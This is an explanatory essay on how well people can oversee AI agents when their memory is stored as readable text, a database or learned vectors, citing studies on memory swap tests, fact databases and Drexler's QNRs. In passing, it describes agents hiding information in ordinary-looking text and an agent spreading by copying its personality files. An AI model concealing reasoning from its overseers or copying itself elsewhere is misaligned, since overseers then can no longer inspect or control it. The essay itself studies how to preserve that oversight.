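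Sheffield and colleagues don't count training between tasks, because they regard it as separate from the agent's reasoning. A company could therefore train its purchasing agent on record C every night and report the same depth as before, even though nobody could read what had changed. They also count written reasoning as readable even if training has garbled it, because they want a measure that doesn't depend on how training turns out. A low depth limits how much hidden reasoning the agent can do, but it doesn't guarantee that the visible reasoning makes sense.

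A model's calculated depth can depend heavily on whether its internal state is judged readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a whole passage over many rounds and passes some internal state from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if people can't read that state, and 1.1 times if they can. A reliable way to read memory vectors would make a similar difference to an agent that stores them. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace written reasoning, and predict that the methods will work less well as models grow.

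### Objections to readable memory

People can't read everything an agent writes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay arguing that agents can learn on the job from written notes, describes a hypothetical agent that does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of notes after each. That is roughly 6,000 words a day, or 25 minutes of reading. A company with 100 such agents would have more than 40 hours of notes to read every day, not counting the much longer documentation the essay also proposes.

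A model can do most of this reading, and people can focus on records that the agent uses often or that concern money and permissions. The model will make mistakes, as the automatic checker in the office assistant tests did. But the company can replace a poor model with a better one and have it reread the old records, as long as those records are readable.

The essay proposes training models to write better notes by testing how well a fresh copy of the model performs with them and penalising length. It acknowledges that the length penalty risks producing very dense notes that people struggle to read. The company could include readability in the reward, but the agent might then learn to write notes that merely please whoever judges them.

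A more troubling objection is that a readable record can have an effect quite different from what its wording suggests. *Semantic HELM* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2023) describes an early readable memory for agents that play simple video games. The system uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to find the words closest to what the agent sees, then passes them to a language model, which serves as the memory. In one game, the agent had to remember an object from the first room and find the same object at the end of a corridor. The memory mostly represented a ball as "miner" and a key as "narrow".

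The agent still learned the game quickly, because it only needed a different word for each of the two objects. An inspector who read "narrow" would probably have thought of the corridor. The language model also compressed the words into a vector before the agent used them, so even correct words wouldn't have shown exactly what the agent acted on. Readable memory still helped Paischer and colleagues find places where the system had misidentified what was on the screen. The agent also performed well with it. In a test of whether it had seen an object before, the agent needed about one-hundredth as many practice steps as earlier methods.

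Auditors can measure the gap between a memory's wording and its effect by changing the memory and observing whether the agent's behaviour changes. This is easier with text than with vectors. To replace a vector with one that has the opposite meaning, an auditor needs an encoder, and can't be sure that the new vector differs from the old one only in the intended way. The gap is therefore a reason to test text memories before trusting them, but it doesn't make vectors preferable.

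Ordinary-looking text can also contain information that a human reader would miss, so a readable store can't guarantee that nothing passes unseen.

Ease of copying is the only respect in which readable memory looks clearly worse than learned memory. If everything an agent has learned is in a few text files, the agent or a thief can take its acquired character elsewhere without stealing the model's weights. The writer Egg Syntax has described how an agent might spread by copying the files that define its personality and starting new agents with them. Learned memory is harder to move to a different model, which offers some protection.

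The company can restrict who reads and copies the files, as it would with passwords, and it needs copies itself for backups and tests. Learned memory also offers little protection within one company, where many agents may run on the same model and share one store. Bad vectors could spread among them as easily as bad sentences and would be harder to notice.

Text also loses detail when the agent summarises, as record C shows. Whether this is a reason to prefer vectors depends on what detail vectors lose.

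### Text and vectors at the same size

The most direct comparison comes from Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, two kinds of memory of a document and asked it questions. The text memory was a summary, and the learned memory was a fixed number of slots, each holding the keys and values that the model computed at one position after reading the document. They trained the model to use each kind and compared the two over a range of matched sizes.

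Text had a larger advantage when the answer appeared word for word in the document or when one piece of evidence was enough. Learned memory was more competitive when the model had to infer the answer or combine several pieces of evidence. These results favour text for storing the purchasing agent's safety rule and the names of certified suppliers. Learned memory might do relatively better at tasks such as judging from fifty deliveries which supplier is becoming unreliable.

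The sizes match only when counted in tokens and slots. Each slot holds keys and values from every layer, so it takes far more storage than a token of text. The study also used documents, so it didn't test whether an agent's records of its own work behave the same way.

Lee and colleagues also tried giving agents both kinds of memory, with 8,000 tokens of text and 128 slots. These sizes are not matched, so the first two rows of the table are not a fair comparison. The figure for learned memory alone is derived from the published averages.

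| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text memory only | 25.9% |
| Learned memory only | About 18% |
| Both, with ordinary training | 24.1% |
| Both, with training that encourages use of each | 28.6% |
| The better of the two separate answers, chosen in hindsight | 32.0% |

With ordinary training, adding the learned memory made the model perform slightly worse than with text alone. Replacing the text memory with one from an unrelated document lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, but doing the same with the learned memory raised it by 2.4, so the model was getting no benefit from the learned memory.

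The better training method gave the model the right memory of one kind and an irrelevant memory of the other, so it had to use text for answers that appeared word for word and learned memory slots for the rest. After this training, swapping in an unrelated learned memory lowered the score by 4.7 points. Performance had risen partly because the model had begun to depend on the memory that people can't read. A company that adds vectors to a readable store should therefore repeat these swap tests after each round of training, since the text may explain less of the agent's behaviour than it used to.

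### Moving facts into a database

Symbolic memory can also store some of what a model would normally hold in its weights. *MemLLM* (Modarressi, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to write facts to a database as it reads and to look them up as it writes. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Washington D.C., capital of, United States". People can inspect and edit the facts. The model predicted text, especially names, better with this memory than without it.

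However, the format is too narrow to hold all of Record B, which would become something like "safety equipment, supplied by, certified supplier" and lose "whatever the price". The database also finds entries by comparing embeddings. This lets "US" match "USA", but it makes the results as hard to explain as those of any embedding search.

*MemLLM* adds a database to a model that has already been trained. Limited Memory Language Models are trained with one from the start. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used a smaller model to mark specific facts, such as dates and places of birth, in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts. They inserted a database lookup before each marked fact in the training text. Training didn't reward the model for predicting the value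 that the lookup returned, so the model learned when to look up a birthday and had little reason to memorise it. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), the version presented at ICLR, gave the models their present name.

The table shows two tests of accuracy. In the first, each model wrote short biographies, and the score is the share of its factual statements that a trusted source supported. In the second, each model filled in a missing fact.

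| Model | Biographies | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 382 million weights, ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| 382 million weights, with database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0% | 60.5% |

The small model with a database scored nearly as well as a model with 18 times as many weights. It had trained only on Wikipedia, which suits both tests, so the fairer comparison is with the ordinary model of the same size. Zhao and colleagues also found no loss on five tests of general language understanding. The model with a database did better than a similar-sized model using ordinary retrieval of whole articles on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%), but much worse on missing facts (58.7% against 75.8%). Whole articles contain information that was left out of the database.

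The design helps oversight most by making facts easy to delete. Someone can remove a fact by deleting its entry, without further training. On a standard test of unlearning, the model lost the targeted facts and kept the rest of its knowledge, while the comparison methods damaged facts that were meant to be kept. Deletion works because training put little pressure on the model to store the facts in its weights. Any fact that the marking step missed could still be in the weights.

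These results show that readable storage can improve performance for one kind of content, short facts about people and places, in models far smaller than the ones that run agents. Habits, skills and exceptions are harder to write as database entries. The model also has to start each lookup, so a purchasing agent built this way could order the helmets without looking up the safety rule in its database, unless the ordering program checked the rule itself.

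### Drexler's middle position

Eric Drexler proposed a compromise in *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021). QNR stands for quasilinguistic neural representation. It keeps something like the structure of a sentence but uses vectors where a sentence has words. Record B might look like this, with each bracket standing for a vector:

```
[safety equipment] --must come from--> [certified supplier]

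|

regardless of

|

v

[price]
```

An inspector could see the record's parts and how they relate, find other records that use the same part, and delete or replace one part without retraining a model. The vector for safety equipment could also capture more than the words do, such as how this company treats flame-resistant jackets, which nobody has written down. Drexler hopes that machines could build up large shared bodies of knowledge in this form, and that people could translate much of it into ordinary language.

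The structure would allow some checks that a plain vector doesn't. A program could confirm that every rule about safety equipment links to some requirement for suppliers. But the content would still be in the vectors, so two records with the same diagram could have different effects, and the vector labelled "certified supplier" might drift until it also covered suppliers whose certificates had expired. By the standard of Sheffield and colleagues, an agent that wrote and reread such records would still have opaque memory, because vectors aren't limited to words whose meanings the model learned from people.

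Drexler proposes a design but doesn't report an experiment on agents, so we don't know how much of the content people could recover. LatentGraphMem, described earlier, is a similar but more cautious design because the answering model receives text.

### Can notes replace changes to the weights?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that agents can learn most of what they need from text. If so, a company gives up little by avoiding learned memory. After each task, the agent writes short notes that stay in its context window and longer documentation that it can search. In the essay's example, the window holds a million tokens, and half is reserved for the current task. At 10,000 tokens a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which receives the notes and condenses them. The agent learns its job from the notes and gains general ability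 from each new model.

Apart from any benefit to oversight, this keeps the company's private information out of training and lets the company change models without retraining anything. According to the essay, results so far have been poor because models write bad notes or apply them in the wrong places, and both problems should shrink. That may be right, but the notes are also condensed every 50 days, and the safety rule was lost in the same kind of step.

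Critics in the discussion below the essay argue that some learning can't be captured in notes. One reader says that a model could play chess after reading the rules and some sample games, but no notes would make it play like the best humans. They expect the same problem with new scientific theories, where an expert needs fluency as well as facts. Another reader compares a model that relies on notes to a person who writes everything down and so never learns it properly. The essay's author replies that a model could improve from game to game by writing down its mistakes and the reasons for them. Neither side offers experimental evidence, and the essay's training scheme is only a sketch.

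In skill library tests by Lin and colleagues, skills that agents wrote from their own successful runs helped, but human-written ones helped more. This suggests that text could have held useful knowledge that the agents failed to write down. The result supports the essay's diagnosis for procedures of this kind, but leaves open whether text could ever make a model a strong chess player.

Much of what the purchasing agent has to learn is rules, prices, names and dates, which text or a database can hold. An agent that does mathematical research for a year might gain more from changes to its weights. Herd, replying to the essay, suggests a mixture in which a company trains a local copy of the model on the skills it needs. He cites anecdotal evidence that training on a few relevant skills doesn't make a model forget much else.

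A mixture would let the company keep its rules readable and train only skills into the weights, but the same examples can teach both. For example, the company might train the agent on six months of orders to make it faster at comparing catalogues. Most of those orders would have gone to the cheapest supplier, so the agent could also learn that preference, and deleting record C from the store would then no longer remove it.
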